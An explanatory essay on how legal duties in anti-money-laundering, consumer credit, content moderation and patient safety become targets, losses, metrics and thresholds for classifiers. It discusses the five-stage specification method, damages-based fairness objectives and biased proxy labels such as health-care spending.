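# Turning protective legal goals into objectives for AI classifiers

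## Legal goals, classifiers and the steps between them

Many laws aim to protect people from harm, for example by stopping criminals from moving money through banks, keeping borrowers out of debts they cannot pay, keeping illegal material off online platforms and sparing patients avoidable injury. The firms and public bodies that carry out these laws often have more cases than their staff can read, so they leave some of the sorting to classifiers, which are models that assign cases to categories, usually by giving each case a score. The law seldom specifies what a classifier should predict, how bad each kind of error is or what score should trigger action, so somebody has to decide these things before the classifier can be built.

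### Purposes and duties, rules and standards

A law's purpose is the result the legislature wants. A duty is what the law requires a particular person to do towards that result. The term "protective objective" refers to the purpose, which is the harm the law exists to prevent or the interest it exists to protect.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), its anti-money-laundering law for banks, insurers and certain traders, is meant, according to its title, to prevent the use of the financial system for money laundering or terrorist financing. A bank can't carry out that goal directly because it doesn't know for certain which money is criminal. Article 69 sets a narrower duty. A bank must report to the national Financial Intelligence Unit, the authority that collects such reports, when it "knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect" that funds come from crime or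 relate to terrorist financing. This is usually called a suspicious activity report, or SAR.

Article 72 of the same regulation protects firms from liability for reports made in good faith, whether or not any illegal activity took place. A bank can therefore meet its reporting duty without preventing any laundering, either by reporting an innocent customer on reasonable grounds or by letting dirty money through when it had no grounds for suspicion.

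Consumer credit law states a duty together with its purpose. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires a lender to assess a consumer's creditworthiness before signing a contract, in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness. The lender may grant the loan only if the assessment indicates that the consumer's obligations are "likely to be met", but the article does not specify how likely this must be. The directive's provisions apply from 20 November 2026.

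Lawmakers can word a duty as a rule or as a standard. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, because drivers can know beforehand what counts as a breach. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and a court may work out what it required only after an accident. Kaplow (1992), in the economic analysis *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge afterwards. Rules also fit their purpose imperfectly, since a driver can break the speed limit harmlessly on an empty road at dawn, or keep to it and still be dangerous at 45 km/h in thick fog.

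The anti-money-laundering regulation contains both rules and standards. Article 74 is a rule that a spreadsheet could apply: traders must report every sale of a car for €250,000 or more, and of a boat or aircraft for €7.5 million or more, if the buyer wants it for non-commercial use. Article 69 is a standard that applies whatever the amount. For large cash payments, the European Union moved from a standard to a rule. An earlier directive subjected traders who handled more than €10,000 in cash to the general anti-money-laundering duties. Many traders understood these duties poorly and few suspicious transactions came to light, so the new regulation caps cash payments at that sum.

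Classifiers matter mostly where the law sets a standard, because a rule such as a price threshold leaves nothing to predict. But a firm that uses a machine to apply a standard to a very large number of cases ends up with something like a rule, such as reviewing every payment that scores 0.8 or more. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) similarly expected lawmakers to use predictive technology to translate complex goals into simple commands, which they called micro-directives, and so to avoid choosing between rules and standards. In anti-money-laundering practice, firms rather than lawmakers mostly write the commands. The EU's new supervisor, AMLA, must issue guidelines on indicators of suspicious activity by 10 July 2027, when the regulation begins to apply. The guidelines will give firms some shared indicators, but turning those into a score and a cut-off will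 still take much more work.

### How a classifier works

A bank might want a classifier to pick out payments for its analysts to examine. The bank starts with past payments. Each payment has features, which are facts such as the amount, the destination country, the age of the account and the number of transfers that week. Each also has a label, the recorded answer to the question the bank wants the model to answer. The label could be 1 if an analyst filed a SAR and 0 if not. The outcome that the label records, here the filing of a SAR, is the target variable.

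Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs lie as close as possible to the labels. "Close" needs a definition, and the loss function supplies it. One simple loss is the squared difference between score and label. For a payment with label 1, a score of 0.9 costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a score of 0.2 costs (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Training looks for the model h with the smallest average loss over all m past cases:

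(1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ stands for the features of case i, yᵢ for its label and L for the loss. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, sets out this principle, known as empirical risk minimisation, and objects that such a loss is an abstract measure of prediction error. It compares a predicted value with a recorded one and leaves out what the error does to anybody. Under the squared loss, a miss on a petty fraud counts for as much as an equal miss on a payment for weapons, unless an engineer has deliberately given the second more weight.

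Once trained, the model gives each new payment a score between 0 and 1. Somebody must then choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a case or acts on it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of its machine learning course, uses the example of a spam filter. With the threshold at 0.5, emails scoring 0.99 and 0.51 both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the first does. The bank might hold a payment that reaches the threshold, or only add it to an analyst's list.

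Each case then ends in one of four ways. The counts below are invented: 10,000 payments, of which 100 are in truth laundering.

| | Laundering | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 320 (false positives) | 400 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 9,580 (true negatives) | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 / 400, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, here 80 / 100, or 80%. Analysts at this bank would find four false alarms for every real case, and the system would miss one laundering payment in five.

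Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system sorts correctly, is 9,660 / 10,000, or 96.6%. A model that never flags anything would score 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 harmless payments. Google also warns that accuracy can be misleading for any task in which one class is very rare.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the bank raises it so that only 100 payments are flagged, 50 of them laundering, precision rises to 50% and recall falls to 50%. The better setting depends on how serious each kind of error is and how rare the harm is. Precision and recall don't account for how serious the errors are.

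The table also depends on knowing which payments were laundering, but a real bank has only its labels. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that performance figures usually come from test cases labelled the same way as the training cases, and so measure how well a model predicts the label. If the labelling process was flawed in both sets, the figures cannot show it.

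### The chain from purpose to action

Several separate choices, usually made by different people, come between the legislature's purpose and a stopped payment or a rejected loan application. For consumer credit, the steps might be as follows.

1. Purpose. The legislature wants fewer people in debts they cannot carry.
2. Duty. The legislature obliges lenders to assess creditworthiness and to lend only where repayment is likely.
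3. Measurable concept. The lender's lawyers and risk managers read "likely to be met" as something observable, such as a low chance of default. Supervisors sometimes narrow the choice with guidance.
4. Target variable. Data scientists turn "default" into a definition that a computer can check, for instance 90 days in arrears within a year.
5. Labels. Engineers look up which past borrowers met that definition, in the lender's files or a credit bureau's.
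6. Loss. Engineers choose how training counts errors, and may simply keep the software's default.
7. Threshold. Managers set the level of risk at which the lender says no, with an eye on bad debts and on lost business.
8. Action. The lender refuses, offers a smaller loan or passes the file to a member of staff.

A lender that buys a finished score from a vendor also adopts the vendor's choices at steps 4 to 6. The law leaves much of what happens between the legal goal and the classifier to the firm. The credit directive requires lenders to establish and document their own assessment procedures, and the European Union added a right for consumers to request human review when the assessment involves automated processing.

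Steps 3 and 4 turn a duty into an operationalisation, a specific and measurable stand-in that engineers can build into a model or test on it. In *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem*, Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2025) explain that classifiers need one because their behaviour comes from training data, so a reviewer has to judge it indirectly, through metrics. In ordinary software, a programmer can write a legal requirement into the code, and a reviewer can check it line by line. Hanson and colleagues propose that legal reasoning should guide the choice of operationalisations and metrics, while machine-learning experts assess feasibility and explain what the results mean. Even then, a good score on a metric makes compliance plausible but cannot prove it, partly because a duty may have several defensible interpretations.

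The little fieldwork available suggests a messier division of labour. Passi and Barocas drew on six months inside a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its project manager asked for "better quality" leads, and the business team decided that a good lead was one the dealer could finance. Few dealers shared their financing decisions, so the teams turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for only about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. Business analysts then introduced a cut-off of 500, based on market analysis and word of mouth, and a data scientist set out to predict who scored above it. His models did little better than chance for people near the cut-off, and the company halted the project. By then, a series of practical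 compromises had led the teams to define "quality" as a credit score over 500. The law affected the project by limiting its data, since the US Fair Credit Reporting Act kept CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without people's consent.

CarCorp wanted sales, and a bank's compliance department would presumably involve its lawyers sooner, but data scientists in other fields also work from the data available. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in healthcare and education and found that they pieced targets together from existing records. They weighed whether a target captured the intended concept, how simple it was, how well a model could predict it, whether it would work in other settings, and the resources it would require. When a candidate proved hard to predict, some swapped it for another. Fifteen interviews in two fields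 cannot establish how banks or platforms work, but the pressure to choose a predictable target should be much the same there. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a tool for teaching about this choice, describes a gap between developers, who may take the target as given, and managers, who may be unaware of what it implies. If that is right, a target that fixes much of a duty's practical meaning can easily be chosen without anyone examining the choice as a legal question.

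The other fields follow the same chain. For online platforms, the European Parliament's summary *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives the aim of the EU's platform law as a safe, predictable and reliable online environment that protects fundamental rights. Patient-safety duties come from medical-device law, professional rules and the law of negligence, the classic source of "reasonable care", rather than from a single statute of this kind. For labels, *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses a missed loan payment to show how "creditworthiness" becomes a number, and *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) describes a health-care system that predicted patients' costs, a proxy that led to avoidable racial disparities.

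| Field | Stated aim of the law | Usual classifier | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | Prevent the use of the financial system for laundering and terrorist financing | Transaction monitoring, which scores payments or customers for review | Whether an analyst escalated or reported an earlier case |
| Consumer credit | Prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness | Credit score, which ranks applicants by risk of default | Missed payments on an earlier loan |
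| Illegal content | A safe and predictable online environment, with fundamental rights protected | Content filter, which scores posts for removal or review | Whether a moderator judged an earlier post to break the rules |
| Patient safety | Keep patients from avoidable harm (an aim common to several laws) | Risk score, which picks out patients for extra attention | A recorded medical event, or a stand-in such as later cost of care |

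None of the labels in the last column is a direct record of the harm in the second.

### Three meanings of "objective"

People who work on these classifiers use "objective" to mean the loss that training minimises, the metric reported to management or a supervisor, or the protection the law is meant to provide. When an engineer says they have "improved the objective", they usually mean the loss, but a lawyer may think they mean the protection.

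The invented bank shows that the three need not change together. Suppose a new version of the model lowers the score of every unflagged harmless payment from 0.3 to 0.1 and changes nothing else. The squared loss on each of those 9,580 payments falls from 0.09 to 0.01, but the bank flags exactly the same payments as before, so precision and recall don't change. Now suppose recall rises from 80% to 90%. The bank catches ten more laundering payments, but if the Financial Intelligence Unit has no staff to read the extra reports, the criminals may keep their money. Conversely, if launderers learn to avoid this bank, less dirty money passes through it, but precision may fall because fewer laundering payments remain among the harmless ones.

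A classifier's objective also depends on whose interests it serves. In a loan decision, Varshney observes, the applicant wants approval regardless of the prospects of repayment, the lender wants to approve only those likely to repay, and society wants a system that does not discriminate against protected groups. The usual loss function matches the lender's view. Article 18 of the credit directive adds to this list the applicant's interest in not becoming over-indebted, which can be a reason to refuse the loan.

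## Turning a legal duty into a specification

### An experiment with speed limits

In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) cites an experiment on speed limits to show how hard it is to tell a machine what to do, even when the rule is simple. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would detect speeding and issue mock tickets. They described the experiment in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a 2013 paper for the We Robot conference at Stanford. Every program ran on the same data, recorded in one car during an hour-long commute. As the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* recounts, the results ranged from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

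The programmers had to settle questions that human enforcement had never forced anyone to answer. One was whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or several hundred. This hardly matters when a police officer uses a speed gun, which usually gives one reading, but it has to be decided when a sensor measures continuously. The programmers also had to decide whether speeding for longer is a worse offence, and whether to tolerate small excesses, as police officers commonly do. A practical reason for some tolerance was that the test car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit.

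Suppose the speed limit is 50 mph and a sensor takes one reading per second. A car drives at 52 mph for two minutes, drops to 49 for five seconds and then drives at 53 for another minute. A program that issues a ticket for every reading above the limit issues 180. One that issues a ticket for each unbroken stretch above the limit issues two. A third that also ignores dips shorter than ten seconds issues one, and a fourth that tolerates speeds up to 5 mph over the limit issues none. All four programs enforce a 50 mph limit, and a programmer can't tell from the road sign which to write.

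The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to implement "the letter of the law". A second received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and a third also heard the specification explained aloud. Shay and her co-authors concluded that results can vary widely unless the responsible authority takes precautions, such as drafting a specification and testing the software rigorously. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that they also warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because details that look minor need a decision from someone with the authority to make rules. Asked by the researchers, the students said they would not want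 to drive on roads policed by their own programs, except for one who would agree if she could write in an exemption for herself.

Students without legal training probably disagreed more than a police force's lawyers would have, and the two extremes reveal little about the typical program. Still, a lawyer who looked up the speed limit might not find out how many offences a minute of speeding amounts to. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), published by the same researchers two years later, argues that legislatures write many laws on the unspoken assumption that officials will enforce them with some leniency. An officer can weigh the circumstances after stopping a driver, but a programmer must make every such decision in advance. Red-light cameras, for example, often have a built-in grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

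A bank faces similar questions when it automates its duty to report suspicious funds. It has to decide whether to score single payments, whole customers or groups of linked accounts, and whether five small transfers in a week count as one suspicion or five. Unlike a speed limit, the duty is a standard, so the bank must also decide what amounts to "reasonable grounds to suspect".

### Why one duty has several specifications

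A firm cannot be sure what a duty requires until a court or supervisor has ruled on it. Hanson and colleagues point out that, until then, the firm's lawyers can only estimate which reading an authority would accept. They contrast this with ethics, where a developer can choose a definition of fairness, argue for it and count the model as fair once it meets that definition. In law, an outside authority makes the final decision, and competent lawyers can disagree beforehand about what it will be.

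The principle of data minimisation in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, can be specified in more than one way. It allows a firm to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. One team might specify this as a stopping rule, under which engineers stop adding training cases when more data no longer noticeably improves the model. Another might keep all the cases but blur the details that identify people. Each reading is defensible but incomplete, because the principle covers both the quantity of data and how identifiable people are in it. A team that adopts the stopping rule must also decide how small an improvement is too small to justify more data.

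How a firm chooses to meet one duty can also change how well the model meets another. Blurring personal details may protect customers' privacy but hide patterns that reveal laundering, and the engineers can't know how much this will weaken detection until they have trained the model. A firm therefore can't assemble a set of lawful models first and then pick the most accurate, because whether a model is acceptable depends partly on its results.

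Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do before anyone builds it, offers limited help. Ruohonen (2025), in *A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering*, found that the field lacks proper definitions of a "legal requirement". Some researchers treat legal requirements as functions the software must perform, others as qualities it must have, such as security or speed. Hanson and colleagues include both, defining a legal requirement as any software requirement that originates in a legally binding source.

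### The five-stage method and its money-laundering example

Hanson and colleagues propose building several defensible versions of a model and comparing them before choosing one. They illustrate this with an invented bank that wants a classifier to sort transactions into likely money laundering and non-suspicious. A positive result sends the transaction to an investigator. The data include the amount, the countries involved and facts about the account holder, such as gender, profession and estimated assets. Hanson and colleagues assume that the labels are correct. A real bank could not assume this, because its labels come largely from its own past suspicions.

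In the first stage, lawyers list the duties that apply and commit to the reading of each that they consider correct. They do this before any results exist, partly to avoid perverse incentives, and then work with requirements engineers to turn the duties into requirements. The invented bank ends up with five: its model must not discriminate by gender, must use no more personal data than necessary, must not itself count as personal data, must be explainable to supervisors, and must cover money-laundering risk at least as well as the bank's current system. The third requirement matters because attackers can sometimes recover facts about individuals from a trained model. Several authorities therefore hold that a model may itself be personal data, in which case people might be entitled to have their information erased from it. The lawyers infer the last two requirements from what the bank would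 need to show in an audit, since no rule about models states them explicitly.

The lawyers also leave two things out. The Court of Justice of the EU allows intrusive monitoring only for the most serious crimes, but the lawyers decide that the model needs no adjustment for this because it looks for a single offence. They also set aside the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions because a human will decide whether to freeze an account. Both decisions are open to dispute, and because the lawyers have already made them, the later comparison doesn't test the alternatives.

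In the second stage, lawyers and data scientists work together to find one or more ways to operationalise each requirement, and a metric or rough rating for judging the result.

| Requirement | Operationalisations | How the team judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| No gender discrimination | Delete the gender field; or delete it and also adjust the model's decisions so that men and women get more similar results | Gap between men and women with similar assets and sources of wealth |
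| Data minimisation | Stopping rule; or stopping rule plus k-anonymity | Share of available data used, and whether k-anonymity was applied |
| Model is not personal data | Do nothing; or apply k-anonymity | Estimated risk of re-identification, from very low to very high |
| Explainability | Logistic regression; or random forest | Rating taken from earlier research |
| Laundering coverage | Count missed laundering as a worse error in training | Recall |

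K-anonymity means coarsening identifying details until each record matches several others on those details. The bank sets k at 7, so every record must match at least six others. A customer's exact assets, for example, might become a range of €1 million to €2 million. Logistic regression adds up weighted features to produce a score, while a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.

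In the third stage, the team combines the options and trains a model for each workable combination. Four of the requirements have two options each, but k-anonymity appears under two of them, and the bank either applies it or doesn't. That leaves three separate choices, so the team has eight models to compare instead of 16. In the fourth stage, which Hanson and colleagues call trade-off mapping, the team sets out how each model does on every metric. The following table gives the main figures.

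| Set | Extra gender adjustment | K-anonymity | Model type | Recall | Precision | Gender disparity | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 84% |
| 2 | No | No | Random forest | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 70% |
| 3 | No | Yes | Logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 70% |
| 4 | No | Yes | Random forest | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 68% |
| 5 | Yes | No | Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 68% |
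| 6 | Yes | No | Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 62% |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 72% |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Random forest | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 65% |

These numbers are illustrative. Hanson and colleagues wrote down "possible results" based on earlier research on such trade-offs, and did not train eight models. They also give accuracies of 0.82 for Set 2 and 0.83 for Set 3. Combined with the precision and recall above, those accuracies would require about 74% of the test payments to be laundering for Set 2 and about 54% for Set 3. The figures could not be measurements, because a single set of test payments could not produce both percentages and laundering is rare in real payment data. The example therefore shows how to make a comparison but provides no evidence about how much recall a bank would lose by protecting privacy.

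In the fifth stage, the team selects a model and writes a legal justification, for instance by arguing that the loss on one duty is proportionate to the gain on another. The hypothetical bank selects Set 3. Its recall of 0.93 is close to the best, and k-anonymity helps with two of the data protection requirements. The team accepts lower precision than in Set 2 and a gender disparity of 0.11. It reasons that some disparity is to be expected and that circumstances missing from the data probably explain part of it, and it recommends close monitoring.

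For every 1,000 laundering payments, Set 3 would catch 930 and raise about 247 false alarms, while Set 2 would catch 920 and raise about 162. With Set 3, the bank would catch ten more laundering payments but investigate about 85 more harmless ones. Both sets use 70% of the data and have almost equal gender disparities, so the main reason to choose Set 3 is k-anonymity. But the lawyers thought k-anonymity was probably more than the law required to keep the model from counting as personal data.

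Another team could use the same table to defend Set 7. Like Set 3, it applies k-anonymity, and it has the same precision, but its gender disparity is 0.03. Its recall is lower, at 0.89, so it misses 40 more payments in every 1,000. A lawyer who worried more about discrimination claims than about the anti-money-laundering supervisor might well prefer it. Hanson and colleagues don't discuss Set 7 when they explain their choice, although it is probably the alternative a customer's lawyer would raise first.

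The example also contains inconsistencies that would leave an auditor unable to tell which model the bank had approved. In the text of the 2025 preprint, Hanson and colleagues call Set 3 a random forest, as they do in an earlier poster, *Approaching the Legal Frontier*. In their list of combinations, however, Set 3 is a logistic regression, and the random forest with the same other options is Set 4, which has recall of only 0.90 and precision of 0.76. They also rate random forests as highly explainable and logistic regression as moderately so, but then defend their choice by saying that random forests are less explainable.

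The method mainly helps by making a firm compare several readings of its duties, when it might otherwise have adopted the first one that worked. It does not tell the firm how to weigh them. The chosen model needs only "reasonable scores" on each metric, and the team decides what is reasonable after seeing the results, so it could pick the model that suits the business and find legal reasons afterwards. As one safeguard, the firm could write down minimum values before training. It could still revise them if no model met them all, but it would then have to explain the change.

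### Damages as error weights

A rival proposal would replace the team's judgement about trade-offs with a sum of money. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* starts from the problem that definitions of fairness conflict, so that a model can seldom satisfy all of them at once, and nobody has an agreed way to weigh one against another. It proposes to take the weights from the courts. The best classifier is then the one that would cost least in damages if the people it had wrongly classified sued:

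LGFO = Σₘ P(m) × Σₓ C(ŷ, yₘ)

Here m is a fairness measure, and P(m) is the probability that a court would prefer that measure. The second sum runs over the example cases x. For each case, ŷ is the model's decision, yₘ is the decision under measure m, and C is the expected award when the two differ. Lawyers estimate the probabilities and the awards.

Suppose a lender's lawyers give a 70% chance that a court would use measure A and a 30% chance that it would use measure B. Each wrongly refused applicant would receive €5,000. With the lender's present settings, 10 refusals are wrong under A and 40 under B, so the expected damages are 0.7 × 10 × €5,000 + 0.3 × 40 × €5,000 = €95,000. With different settings, 14 refusals are wrong under A and 20 under B, which reduces the expected damages to €79,000. The lender should switch, even though the new settings do worse under A, the measure the court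 is more likely to use.

Two reasons support trusting damages as a guide. First, legislatures and courts are publicly accountable for how they balance people's interests, which a team of engineers usually isn't. Second, judges set damages to compensate people for the harm they have suffered, so if awards match the harm, a firm that minimises the damages it owes also minimises the harm it causes.

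*Legally grounded fairness objectives* reports a trial on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. The method left the classifier unchanged and searched for the pair of thresholds, one for each racial group, with the lowest cost. The resulting thresholds were 0.54 and 0.41, whereas the uncorrected system used 0.5 for both groups. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions fell from 0.236 to 0.029, and the gap in error rates fell from 0.162 to 0.033. Accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.7%. A third measure, of whether a prediction is equally reliable for both groups, worsened from 0.062 to 0.154. The trial shows that the calculation is feasible and changes the balance between measures, but it cannot show that the new balance is the one society wants, because that depends on the estimated awards.

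A defendant might also sue over the use of separate thresholds by race, since discrimination law often restricts treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The formula would account for such a claim only if the lawyers had included a measure that forbids separate thresholds.

More generally, harms that seldom reach a court may receive little weight, because the lawyers need past awards to estimate C. Where there are few cases they have to guess, and a firm that treats the absence of awards as the absence of harm will enter zero. The formula itself does not reduce the weight of these harms. It assumes a lawsuit and has no term for the chance of one, so a harm that nobody sues over could in principle count in full.

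The problem becomes worse if a firm weights each error by the damages it expects to pay. Suppose one kind of error costs each victim €5,000 but only one victim in 1,000 sues, while another costs €2,000 and one in ten sues. The firm then expects to pay €5 per victim for the first error and €200 for the second. The more harmful error gets one-fortieth of the weight, perhaps only because its victims are poorer or never learn what happened to them.

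Sometimes the law rules out damages, as the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation does for reports made in good faith. A formula based on damages therefore assigns no damages to a mistaken good-faith report, however much trouble it causes the customer. Missed laundering is also hard to value, because victims of the underlying crime may never find out which bank handled the money, and supervisors punish banks with fines rather than damages. The proposal suits wrongs with an identifiable claimant and a record of past awards, such as discrimination in hiring, much better than duties that public authorities enforce on everyone's behalf.

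*Legally grounded fairness objectives* acknowledges some of these limits. It concedes that the legal system is an imperfect and biased guide to social cost, that most legal systems don't explicitly use formal fairness measures, and that firms would have to repeat the estimates for each jurisdiction. It argues that courts are still plausibly less biased, or at least more accountable, than a technical team working alone. That is a fair argument for consulting past awards, but a weaker one for treating them as decisive where few people sue.

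### Giving a model the standard itself

Nay suggests relying less on detailed specifications and instead telling a language model to meet a legal standard. His example is an automated financial adviser. A client first asks it to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it takes enormous risks. Its designers then change the goal to maximising the probability of a comfortable minimum, and her wealth ends up in assets she can't sell. An instruction to act as a fiduciary, someone legally required to put a client's interests first, would draw on a long history of court decisions about what loyal advisers do.

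A legal duty can serve as a specification only if the model can interpret it correctly. Nay tested several models on thousands of questions drawn from US court opinions about fiduciary duties. The best model answered 78% correctly, compared with 27% for a model from 2020. Those figures are nearly four years old, and language models have become far more capable since.

Better understanding would help with details that no specification foresaw, such as the assets that nobody would buy. But a bank that asked a language model whether each payment gave "reasonable grounds to suspect" laundering would still have to decide what information to give the model, what level of confidence should bring in an investigator, and how to check the answers. The bank would also rely on an estimate of what an authority would say, as it does when it asks its lawyers.

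### Whether a metric can establish legality

All these approaches rely on metrics at some point, and some legal scholars doubt that any metric can establish that a system is lawful. Hanson and colleagues draw this objection from three works on EU discrimination law, including *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) and a 2023 paper by Weerts and colleagues subtitled *Why the Law Is Not a Decision Tree*. On this view, a firm that has trained its model to satisfy a fairness metric may still have discriminated illegally. A court would treat the metric as one piece of evidence in deciding whether the firm had respected people's rights in the circumstances.

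Part of the difficulty is that many rights belong to individuals, and metrics that describe groups can miss violations of them. Suppose a bank's model flags women who own construction firms more often than men who do, and male nurses more often than female nurses. Across all customers, the two effects could cancel out and leave an average gender disparity of zero. A woman whose payments the bank held up because she was a woman in construction would still have a complaint despite that average.

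Metrics also go out of date when a court reinterprets a duty. A figure that was informative during development may no longer measure what the duty requires, even though the model and its score are unchanged. Hanson and colleagues therefore say that metrics need to evolve with new rulings, so the legal work continues after the bank starts using its model.

Measurement is still useful, and Wachter and her co-authors proposed a metric. Conditional demographic disparity, the gender measure in the bank example, compares groups after allowing for relevant differences between their members. They offered it as a standard starting point that fits how the Court of Justice assesses apparent (prima facie) discrimination. A court can therefore take a large disparity as a reason to ask the firm for an explanation, though a small disparity does not prove that the firm has done nothing wrong.

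Hanson and colleagues accept the objection but reply that firms must still choose. A bank can't wait for a final judgment before deciding how to monitor payments, and if it doesn't specify its duties, its engineers will do so through the data and software they use. The bank can make a reasoned estimate, test the alternatives and record why it preferred one.

This is a convincing case for keeping records, but it doesn't answer the objection, since a well-documented choice can still turn out to be unlawful. The value of the records depends on what they contain. A supervisor would learn very little from a report by the invented bank that Set 3 had a recall of 0.93. The supervisor, or a customer's lawyer, would have a specific decision to challenge if the records showed that the bank had seen Set 7, which had about a quarter of Set 3's gender disparity, and had rejected it to catch 40 more of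 every 1,000 laundering payments.

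## Choosing what to predict in safety-critical decisions

The invented bank could compare its eight models because Hanson and colleagues assumed that its labels correctly identified which payments were laundering. In health care, child protection and criminal justice, organisations seldom have such a record of the harm they are meant to prevent. A hospital wants to know which patients are sickest, but insurance files show what each patient's care cost. A child protection agency wants to know which children are in danger, but its files show which children the authorities removed from home. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but police files show who was arrested.

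### How an accurate model can be wrong about the harm

The recorded label can be written as the true outcome plus an error:

Y = Y* + e

Here Y* is the true outcome, Y is the label and e is the error. Random errors mostly average out over many cases. An error that is the same for everybody shifts all the scores but doesn't change how people rank. The serious problem is an average error that differs between groups, because a model trained on the label learns that difference as if it were real.

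Suppose a hospital has two places on a programme for its sickest patients. Patients in group A get all the care they need. Patients in group B each miss $3,000 worth of care a year because the clinic is far away and they can't take time off work.

| Patient | Group | Cost of care needed (Y*) | Error (e) | Recorded spending (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 2 | A | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
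| 3 | B | $10,000 | −$3,000 | $7,000 |
| 4 | B | $8,000 | −$3,000 | $5,000 |

A model that predicted spending perfectly would pick patients 1 and 2 but not patient 3, who is as ill as patient 1 and sicker than patient 2. The model's loss would already be zero, so neither more data nor a better algorithm would help.

Many labels are a yes or no, such as whether the police arrested someone. For these, the chance of a positive label has two parts:

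P(label) = P(harm) × P(record | harm) + P(no harm) × P(record | no harm)

The vertical bar means "given". Two groups with the same rate of harm can therefore be labeled at different rates, because harm goes unrecorded more often in one group or because people in one group who did no harm end up with a record more often.

### Health-care spending as a proxy for illness

The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that health systems in the United States used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, which outsiders can rarely obtain for a commercial product. The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital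 automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical spending the next year. It did not use race as an input. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, average spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

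The two results are consistent because the hospital's Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This gap is e in the formula. Obermeyer and colleagues list several probable causes. Poorer patients find it harder to travel to appointments or leave work, even with insurance, and some Black patients trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them.

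Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the gap's effect on admissions with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no model could predict perfectly, so a hospital shouldn't expect so large a change from a new label. In a more realistic experiment, they trained three new models in the same way on different labels and looked at the roughly 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

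| Label | Share of all spending in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice among the three labels almost doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. All three labels are defensible, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at predictive performance might see little reason to prefer one.

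Doctors made the final decisions on most patients, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each score band would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted spending reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no other change to the model. A count of chronic conditions is still only a proxy, however. It misses undiagnosed illnesses, which patients who rarely see a doctor may have, and it can give a mild condition the same weight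 as a severe one.

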